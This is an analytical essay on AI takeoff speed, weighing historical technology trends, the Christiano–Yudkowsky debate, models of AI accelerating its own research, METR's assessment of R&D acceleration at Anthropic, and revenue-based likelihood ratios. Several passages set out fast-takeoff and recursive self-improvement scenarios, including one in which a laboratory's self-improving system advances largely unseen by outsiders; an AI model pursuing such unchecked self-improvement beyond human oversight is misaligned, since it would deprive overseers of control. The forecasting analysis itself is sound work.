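In a 2006 paper, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee tracked progress in the storage, transmission and processing of information over about a century, whatever technology was in use. Storage, for example, went from punched cards to magnetic tape to discs. They found that all three improved roughly exponentially, by something like 20% to 40% a year depending on the measure, with little sign of a break when one technology replaced another.

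The two studies are compatible, because a step that transforms a market can be small compared with a century of progress. If a technology improves 30% a year, a threefold step is about four years of progress. Over 100 years it improves more than a hundred-billion-fold, so the step hardly shows on a graph of the whole century.

The economist William Nordhaus found one major break in the history of computing. In a 2007 study, he estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation in the nineteenth century. Progress became much faster around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Later changes had less effect on the rate of progress. In his data, the rate barely changed around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET.

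The wartime break seems to have included a one-time jump in computing speed. The Harvard Mark I, a machine with electrical switches and moving parts, went into use in 1944 and did about three additions a second. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed a year later, did 5,000. That is nearly 11 doublings, which would take about 20 years even if speed doubled every two years. The practical gain was smaller, because setting up ENIAC for a new problem could take days or weeks.

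### Which technologies AI resembles

Applying any of these rates to AI requires deciding which technologies AI resembles. Christiano expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky's examples included nuclear weapons and the Wright Flyer.

Cotra explained why Christiano and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the Wright Flyer. In Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight, with something like AlexNet, and was now in the long period of improvement that followed. For Yudkowsky, the first flight would be the first AGI, and earlier AI would be as unrelated to it as ships were to the Flyer. The history of aviation can't settle their disagreement, because the answer depends on whether current AI is an early version of AGI or something else.

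The Atlantic record also fits neither of their views neatly. The Flyer broke no record that mattered much, as Christiano would expect. But 16 years later, after governments had spent heavily on aeroplanes during a world war, the Atlantic record jumped by 351 years' worth of progress, so the investment did not prevent a jump.

Yudkowsky used Bitcoin to argue that the modern economy blocks small improvements and rewards only those big enough to get around regulation. An inventor could not get rich from a digital currency 10% better than e-gold, an earlier one, because e-gold was already illegal. Bitcoin could reach a trillion dollars in value because regulators failed to stop it for long enough. On this view, regulation can create a threshold, much as the width of the Atlantic did, even if the technology improves smoothly. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI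 of the time. Its size makes Bitcoin a weak guide to a technology with far more money behind it, but his reply doesn't address whether regulation creates thresholds.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that we can learn anything about AGI from bridges and steamships. He said that someone already in a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, so he thought people should reason about intelligence directly and largely ignore how little impact the first telescope had. Yudkowsky compared using base rates to standing at the dawn of humanity and measuring how high different animals fly, in order to estimate the chance that a species would one day leave the atmosphere.

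Shah replied that a base rate is still a reasonable place to start. If one technology in 20 had jumped in the relevant way, he would begin at 5% and adjust that estimate when he learned something that set AI apart. Nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which would have been a good reason to raise the estimate for them. He knew of nothing similar for AI, since he did not see the human brain as different in kind from an artificial neural network. Byrnes does see such a difference, in how the two learn, so whether to adjust the base rate for AI depends on the argument about the brain.

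A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can draw any conclusion they like from history by choosing the technology, period and measure. The telegraph illustrates the problem well, but some choices are still better than others. AI companies spend heavily and try to improve the abilities they measure, and a new model usually has to compete with older ones at the same work. Telecommunications and computing have resembled AI in these ways much more than pyramids or bombs have. Most changes of method in those two industries had little effect on the long-run trend.

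The main exception is the arrival of electronic computers, which may be the best comparison for the learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. ENIAC did with electronics what earlier machines had done with moving parts, whereas the MOSFET replaced one kind of electronic switch with another. ENIAC was more than a thousand times as fast as the Mark I, and computing improved far more quickly afterwards than before.

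## Whether progress without jumps can still become a fast takeoff

Progress is smooth if each result follows closely from earlier ones, however long the whole takeoff lasts. In most technologies, smooth progress is usually slow too, because people do the research at a pace that changes little from year to year. AI may be different because of *research feedback*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress could then accelerate into a fast takeoff even without a new paradigm or a system far better than the one before it. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate would happen in months.

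### Doublings that get shorter

Christiano described a simple version in 2021. Suppose AI output doubles once a year for several years while people do most of the research. Eventually AI's own contribution to AI progress overtakes the old human rate. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, and r is less than one, then

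total time = first doubling ÷ (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (r = 1/2), all the doublings together take no more than 12 months, however many there are. Ten doublings, which would make AI output about a thousand times larger, would finish about nine hours before the end of the year.

This curve has no jump in it, although any real system would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments before reaching the end. If developers released a model at every doubling, each would arrive less than a year ahead of the old trend, far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. If they released one every two months, the first five would improve on their predecessors by factors of 1.2, 1.25, 1.33, 1.5 and 2, compared with about 1.12 before the acceleration. Only the sixth model would look like a jump, and the takeoff would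 be over by the time it was released.

The value of r depends on how much harder the next doubling is and how much faster research has become. If doubling AI output doubles the speed of research, and the next doubling needs no more work than the last, r is one half. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If each doubling needs 1.8 times as much work as the last, r is 0.9 and the same series takes five years. If it needs twice as much, AI output keeps doubling every six months, and if it needs more than that, progress slows down.

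Christiano's series assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers. He thought people and AI together would probably make faster progress than AI alone, so the acceleration would start earlier and build more gradually. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible combined the shrinking doublings with no earlier effect on the physical economy, which he called "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". He expected computing and AI to make up 10% to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

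### A threshold

Yudkowsky's comparison was with a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at 0.999 new fissions per fission than at 1.001. We can apply the same arithmetic to research. Suppose each improvement that people make to AI enables AI to find m more, each of those enables another m, and so on. While m is below one,

total improvements = human improvements ÷ (1 − m)

When m is 0.5, feedback doubles what people achieve. At 0.9, feedback multiplies it by ten, and at 0.999, by a thousand. If m is above one, the improvements keep multiplying without any more human work.

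Growth can be slow even after m crosses the threshold. When m is 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is about 13 years if a round of research takes a week. When m is 1.5, it takes less than two weeks. The amount of warning therefore depends on how quickly m rises. If m rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over several years, everyone will see progress go from twice to ten times the rate people could manage alone before growth becomes explosive. If one discovery takes m from 0.2 to 1.5, the only warning will be progress 25% faster than that rate.

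Cotra put the disagreement in similar terms in 2021. She asked how long an AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help. Everyone in the discussion agreed that GPT-3 would never do so. Cotra thought Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from "never" to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a long time and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

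Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a laboratory has an AI tentatively help build smaller AIs in a dozen experiments. It then applies the next generation to itself, gets a much better system and gives that system ten times as much computation. People outside the laboratory might notice very little. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, so people would get no warning from world output either. Cotra replied that AI could still bring huge gains in lightly regulated industries, such as hardware and software research. If she was right, AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

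### The evidence from Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI progress was accelerating. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 change of slope, so this would be a second acceleration.

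The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Epoch AI's public index also showed little sign of a new acceleration by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 landed almost exactly on the existing trend line. Perhaps Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would make its progress steeper than the field's.

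An index can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

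METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it clear that the difference between models caused the speed-up, but the experiment covered only one task, which had an obvious score. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

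### Anthropic's statements about its own threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI speeding up AI research, which has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computation or other inputs.

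Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had sped up progress significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, which is indistinguishable from two if the errors are as large as those in METR's own estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the twofold threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

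In early November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, an expectation is enough. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by people who can see the redacted evidence, and it does not confirm METR's measurement.

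### The evidence from Google DeepMind

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment.

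In a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

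The two statements can both be true, because AI can do much of the work in some parts of research without making the whole much faster. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and she cannot skip the other half, even instant programming only doubles her output. Google also released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, so some of the benefit may have come after the October report. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that could be compared with the index.

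Google found no acceleration even though AI already wrote most of its production code. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic may not apply to other companies.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the size of this speedup. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

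Some progress comes from using more computation in training, which faster researchers do not provide. To double the overall rate of progress, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the range that would follow if computation supplied between a third and a half of normal progress. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

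speed of discovery = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its usual trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on a roughly tenfold speed-up, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelvefold.

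The answer depends heavily on how much of normal progress comes from computation. If the share is three quarters, as Epoch AI's figures suggest for the years before 2024, doubling progress would require algorithms to improve five times as fast and labour to rise 25-fold. That is hard to believe, so either algorithms now matter more than they did or AI has not doubled progress by itself.

### What one year of faster progress implies

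Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings similarly and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Christiano's series gives the same date. Over the last year, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the next two three months, and so on. The series then ends 12 months from now. But a different r gives a very different future from the same starting point:

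| Time for each two years' worth of progress, relative to the last | Progress in the next 12 months, in years at the old rate | When the series ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | After 12 months |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | After 28 months |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | After 9 years |
| 1 | 2 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | Never |

We can't tell which row is right from a single, loosely measured doubling of the rate. Even another year of data might not distinguish the last three rows, although one ends in an explosion and another in a slowdown. The lack of visible bottlenecks is some evidence against the slower rows, but a bottleneck often becomes visible only after everything around it has sped up.

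The evidence counts against the version of the threshold picture in which AI contributes almost nothing to research until it suddenly does everything. If AI alone has nearly doubled progress, m is already a little under a half in the simple model above. Yudkowsky could reply that another discovery might still raise m above one.

### Whether paradigm shifts would come sooner

Extrapolating a trend fitted to calendar years assumes that the amount of research done each year will roughly follow its past pattern. If AI does ten years of a researcher's work in one, paradigm shifts could also come closer together. Reasoning models came seven years after the transformer. If a change that important always takes seven years of research at human pace, the gap would shrink to a little over two years in Cotra's model, where ten times as much labour makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast.

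More frequent paradigm shifts could make progress faster without making it less smooth. One estimate is that the transformer was worth ten months of progress at the old rate. If every shift is worth that much, a shift every seven years adds about 12% to that rate, while one every 27 months adds 37%. Each shift would also stand out less, because an advance worth ten months of progress on the old trend is worth only five on a trend twice as steep.

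However, AI may be much better at refining a paradigm than at finding a new one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and developers have released stronger models since. But the contrast with METR's experiment makes sense, because someone inventing a training method first has to work out what is worth trying, while someone speeding up a script already has a number to improve.

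If that difference lasts, research feedback will at first extend the existing paradigm. AI would make the small improvements quickly, which by Christiano's reasoning leaves less room for a large jump. Companies would also have less reason to switch to a new paradigm.

Once somebody found a new paradigm, AI could refine it very quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. At ten times the speed, the same progress would take six months, provided labour and not computation limited the work. Byrnes estimates that getting from a new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years. A thousand AI researchers could do that much work in eleven days if they could divide it perfectly. The developer's engineers might see the system pass through every intermediate stage, but people outside the company would probably see only the finished version.

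## How far the smooth record should change one's estimate

A smooth record supports one view over another only if the record was more likely under the first view. The *likelihood ratio* is the record's probability under the first view divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If someone thinks slow and fast takeoff are equally likely, then sees evidence that is three times as likely under slow takeoff, their odds become 3 to 1 in favor of slow takeoff, which is a 75% chance.

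### Christiano's revenue argument

In 2023 Christiano proposed a ratio of this kind, using money instead of benchmark scores. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, they will earn less, but the theory does not specify how much less. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million a year, about what ten people might manage, to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly across the six powers of ten in that range, so a fast takeoff was as likely to begin between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

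Each time revenue passes a level and no takeoff has happened, the part of the range below that level drops out. Slow takeoff predicted that revenue would pass all these levels, so:

likelihood ratio = 6 ÷ (6 − powers of ten passed)

Revenue of $1 billion is two powers of ten above $10 million, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 4, or 3 to 2 in favour of slow takeoff. Revenue of $100 billion is four powers above, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 2, or 3 to 1.

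Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion within another two or three years, if not sooner. That was about right. Efrati, in *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, reported that AI start-ups had passed $15 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) two and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* cites the best figure for 2026, an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, with double counting removed. That is 4.24 powers of ten above $10 million, so the ratio is now about 3.4 to 1.

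Errors in the revenue figure hardly affect this result. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's figure at $50 billion. If the industry estimate were also $20 billion too high, the ratio would fall only from 3.4 to 3.3. Counting only the two largest start-ups also makes little difference. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, which gives a combined annual rate of $108 billion and a ratio of just over 3. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share.

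A likelihood ratio of 3.4 against fast takeoff would lower Christiano's 2018 estimate of its probability from one in three to 13%. Someone who began at 90% would still be at 72%.

The smooth record also does little to refute the even spread. Someone who accepted that spread when revenue was $1 billion should have given a 56% chance that a fast takeoff would begin before revenue reached $175 billion. No fast takeoff began in that range, but they should have given that outcome a 44% chance.

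Christiano admitted that this kind of evidence can only accumulate in favor of slow takeoff. He compared it to a disagreement in which Alice thinks the world will end on a certain date, while Bob thinks it could end at any time before then. Bob's view becomes less likely every day the world survives, though he could still turn out to be right.

### Does a fast takeoff predict low revenue?

Byrnes objected that his belief in fast takeoff does not predict revenue from language models, just as the law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust it less after measuring the actual half-life. Byrnes does not consider language models an early form of AGI, so he would forecast their revenue as he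 would for other software, from what they can do and how large the markets are.

He also thought the first billion dollars proved very little. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so nobody reasonable would have expected AI to stay below $1 billion forever. In his view, Christiano's theory could be tested only by its controversial prediction, that AI would pass $100 trillion before any sudden takeoff, and not by its obvious one, that AI would become a billion-dollar industry.

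Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about earlier AI. If language models transform the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow, whether or not they are related to AGI. To expect a fast takeoff, Byrnes must therefore expect their impact to stop growing at some point, and Christiano asked him where. If Byrnes had always expected it to stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, no revenue so far would count against his view. But he would need a reason why AI could generate $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

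Byrnes suggested that language models might level off at roughly the importance of the internet, which he thought had an economic impact of more than $10 trillion. An impact of that size would be enormous by ordinary standards but would not change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano thought a more realistic way to avoid the problem was to expect AGI so soon that other AI would not have time to grow.

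Byrnes is right that the even spread was Christiano's invention. The choice of range also matters more than the exact revenue figure. Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, and Byrnes's point about translation is a good reason to start it at $1 billion:

| Range for revenue before a fast takeoff | Ratio at $175 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.4 to 1 |
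| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.5 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.3 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.8 to 1 |

Byrnes could avoid changing his estimate at all only if he had been sure beforehand that language models would earn at least $175 billion. He can claim some of that confidence, since he said in 2023 that he was mostly surprised the figure was so low.

Yudkowsky can rely less on this defence because he did make predictions about money. When Christiano described a future with trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model (Yudkowsky and Christiano). A week later he said that an observer should weakly begin to favour Christiano's view once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favour it by 20 to 1 (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky).

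OpenAI has arguably passed the first of these levels. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Its costs were thus about $21 billion, or about $84 billion a year at that rate. That total covers all of the company's work, including serving customers, so it is only loosely comparable with the single projects Yudkowsky had in mind. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this spending is weak evidence for Christiano's view.

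Christiano also named evidence that would have moved him the other way, including slow growth of the AI industry, AI that looked very smart but added little value, and a sharp break in the relation between a model's size and its performance. The industry clearly did not grow slowly.

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated an update of about 2 to 1 toward slower takeoff. He based this on the enormous investment in AI, which gradual views predicted and Byrnes's view did not. He called the update fairly small and said it would make little difference to someone already very confident. It would lower a 90% belief in fast takeoff to 82%.

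Multiplying all these ratios together would be wrong, because investment, revenue and benchmark scores all rose largely because language models became useful. Byrnes similarly said that people who had not expected language models to do so much should change their minds, but that he then learned nothing more from the revenue figure.

Christiano also raised his estimate from 25% to 50% that scaling up deep learning would be enough to transform the world, based partly on what the models could do. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if scaling would be enough and about 25% likely otherwise, and this ratio of at least 4 to 1 contributed to the change. But his estimate is about whether transforming the world requires a new paradigm, not what would happen if one arrived.

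### The Codex forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had made smaller forecasts in September 2021 about Codex, a language model that writes code, which OpenAI had recently introduced. Christiano expected its annual income to rise quickly to something below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two and many programmers adopted it.

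Starting from $10 million, five yearly doublings give $320 million in 2026. The real figure is far higher, although income from coding is hard to separate from the rest. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that 34 AI start-ups had nearly $80 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic earned about half, thanks to its AI for coding and other office work. If only a tenth of Anthropic's share came from coding, that would be $4 billion, more than twelve times Christiano's figure. To grow from $10 million to $4 billion in five years, revenue would have to double every seven months.

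Christiano better predicted the shape of the curve. Josh You and Lynette Bye found in their Epoch AI article that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Growth was extremely fast and still accelerating, but it continued from year to year, and no product suddenly went from no revenue to billions of dollars.

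Revenue grew less smoothly at individual companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

In 2021 Yudkowsky half-offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. He would have won, but betting against one narrow forecast does not require a theory of takeoff. They also discussed a bet that Christiano would win if income grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if growth was jumpier. Christiano would probably have won that bet on the combined figures, though growth was uneven enough that they could have disputed the result.

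Neither forecast did well. Yudkowsky's allowed for almost any outcome, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong. Christiano expected smooth growth, but that wasn't enough to predict how steep it would be, and his forecast of the rate was far off.

### Three hypotheses about smoothness

Revenue is evidence about takeoff as a whole. A simpler example shows what a smooth record implies about a change of paradigm. Consider three hypotheses:

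- Progress is smooth under any paradigm.
- Progress is smooth within a paradigm but often jumps when the paradigm changes.
- Progress is jumpy throughout.

Suppose, for illustration, that each hypothesis starts with a one in three chance. A new result within a paradigm lands near the trend 95% of the time under the first two hypotheses and 70% of the time under the third. When the paradigm changes, the chance of avoiding a large jump is 95% under the first hypothesis, 50% under the second and 70% under the third.

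Now suppose that ten results in a row land near the trend, all within one paradigm. The probability of this is 0.95^10, or 60%, under each of the first two hypotheses, and 0.7^10, or 3%, under the third:

| Evidence | Smooth under any paradigm | Smooth only within one | Jumpy throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ten results near the trend | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| The same, then a shift without a jump | 64% | 34% | 2% |
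| The same, then a shift with a jump | 9% | 89% | 3% |

The ten results nearly eliminate the third hypothesis, but they leave the first two equally likely. A hundred more results would not help distinguish them, because both predict the same thing until the paradigm changes. This is the main weakness in using the record of pretraining against someone like Byrnes, who never claimed that progress in language models would be jumpy.

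A paradigm shift does help distinguish the two hypotheses, but a jump is stronger evidence than the absence of one. A shift with a jump favours the second hypothesis by 10 to 1. A shift without a jump favours the first by only 1.9 to 1, so it would take four of these in a row to raise the first hypothesis above 90%.

The table probably overstates how much the ten results show, because it treats them as independent. Successive language models share their architecture, much of their training data and a steadily growing budget. If the ten results count as only three independent ones, the third hypothesis has a 17% chance instead of 2%.

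The depth of the shift also matters. When developers added reinforcement learning to language models, progress sped up but made no large jump. If the second hypothesis implies even odds of a jump at a change like that, the lack of one is moderately good evidence for the first. But under a version closer to Byrnes's view, there might be an 85% chance that merely adding a training stage would cause no jump. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1 to 1, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises only from 49% to 52%.

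A fourth possibility is that progress stays smooth through every shift except the last, and no observation of this kind would help assess it. Yudkowsky has described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and said that he and Christiano would both tend to predict the near future by extending straight lines. If the last shift is different for a specific reason, such as AI becoming able to improve itself without help, then smooth earlier shifts don't count against this possibility, and people can judge it only by whether the reason is a good one.

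### The chance of a shift and the chance of a jump

The probability of a jump caused by a new paradigm has two parts:

chance of such a jump = chance of a shift × chance of a jump if there is a shift

In 2025, Greenblatt gave a 65% chance that language models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, would be the key route to AI that can fully automate AI research, assuming such AI arrives before 2035. That leaves a 35% chance of some other route. He held the 65% loosely, but found it hard to imagine moving above 90% or below 30%.

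He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI fully automates AI research. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He put the chance of such a jump at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence at about 20%. He gave about a 3% chance of something closer to Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end graphics chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

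If all such jumps came from new paradigms, the first two figures would imply a 29% chance of a jump given a shift (10 ÷ 35). Greenblatt did not state this number, and his 65%, unlike his 10%, is conditional on AI automating research before 2035. The 10% also includes jumps from big algorithmic improvements within the existing paradigm. If those account for half of the risk, the chance of a jump given a shift falls to 14%.

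The product depends heavily on both parts. The pairs below are illustrative, and the last is meant to resemble Byrnes's position, though he gave no such figures:

| Chance of a shift | Chance of a jump, given a shift | Chance of a jump from a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |

Steady progress in language models mainly affects the first column, because the longer they keep improving, the more likely it is that they can automate research without a successor. It has little effect on the second column, where the evidence has to come from earlier changes of method and from other technologies.

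Greenblatt's 65% may already be out of date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 both performed well above his expectations. He predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. He expects 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. His forecast makes a change of paradigm look less likely, but it leaves out work that needs new ideas, which is where Byrnes expects language models to fall short.

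A respondent to Greenblatt suggested replacing 2035 with 2030 or 2032, arguing that by then growth in computing power would have to slow and developers would be running out of easily available text. If language models had not automated AI research by then, that would be strong evidence that the field needed a new paradigm. The trend is evidence against needing a new paradigm today, but it could become evidence for needing one if it stops within a few years.

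A jump equal to a given number of years of progress could also have much larger effects under a new paradigm. Greenblatt estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a language model by about one standard deviation of human ability, or 15 points on an IQ scale, but he could easily imagine four to six standard deviations under other conditions. A 400-fold increase, or 2.6 tenfold steps, would then improve a system by 10 to 16 standard deviations instead of about 2.6, which could take it from average human ability to far beyond any person.

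### When the next paradigm might arrive

These figures don't cover when a shift might happen, which Alexander estimates with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that the transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen. He concludes that there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm as important as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within five.

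The calculation assumes that the present is a random point in the life of the current paradigm. If the paradigm is t years old, the chance that it ends within another s years is then:

chance = s ÷ (t + s)

For example, a paradigm that is t years old has an even chance of being in the second half of its life, in which case it has at most t years left. It has a 25% chance of being in the last quarter, in which case it has at most t ÷ 3 years left. That is three years for the transformer, which is nine years old, and a little over five for a paradigm that is sixteen. The transformer also has a 25% chance of being in the first quarter of its life, in which case it will last at least another 27 years.

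Alexander's own list of landmarks can't test the law, because the law would pass whatever the dates were. For example, 43 years separate the multi-layer network of 1967 from modern deep learning in 2010. The next landmark was closer than the last one in the second half of that period, but not in the first. The same is true of any completed gap, whatever its length, so the law is right half the time when averaged over the whole gap.

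A harder test is to look only at paradigms that had already lasted nine years. Alexander's list has at most two earlier examples. The gap that began with the first neural networks in the 1950s ended within eight more years, while the gap that began in 1967 lasted another 34. The law's median of nine more years falls between them, but two results this far apart are consistent with almost any theory.

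Another approach is to assume that major shifts arrive at random at a constant average rate. Two shifts in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, deep learning and the transformer, imply a 31% chance of another within three years. Two in the 59 years since 1967 imply only 10%. Alexander's 25% is within this range, but the range mostly depends on when one starts counting. Which shifts one counts matters just as much. If step-by-step reasoning in 2024 counts as a shift of the same importance, Lindy's law gives an even chance of the next one within two years.

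Alexander thinks Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast and AI will increasingly help them. This could make the wait much shorter. If a shift requires a certain amount of research rather than a number of years, and research grows by 20% a year, applying the law to the research done since 2017 gives a 25% chance of a shift within 1.3 years and a 50% chance within 3.2. But easy ideas also run out, and Alexander argues that in most fields the two effects roughly cancel, which would lead back to the original figures.

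If he is right that companies will avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, the wait for a new one could be longer than Lindy's law suggests, so the Lindy estimate isn't an upper bound. Even if a new paradigm of the right size arrives, it might not be the one that AGI needs.

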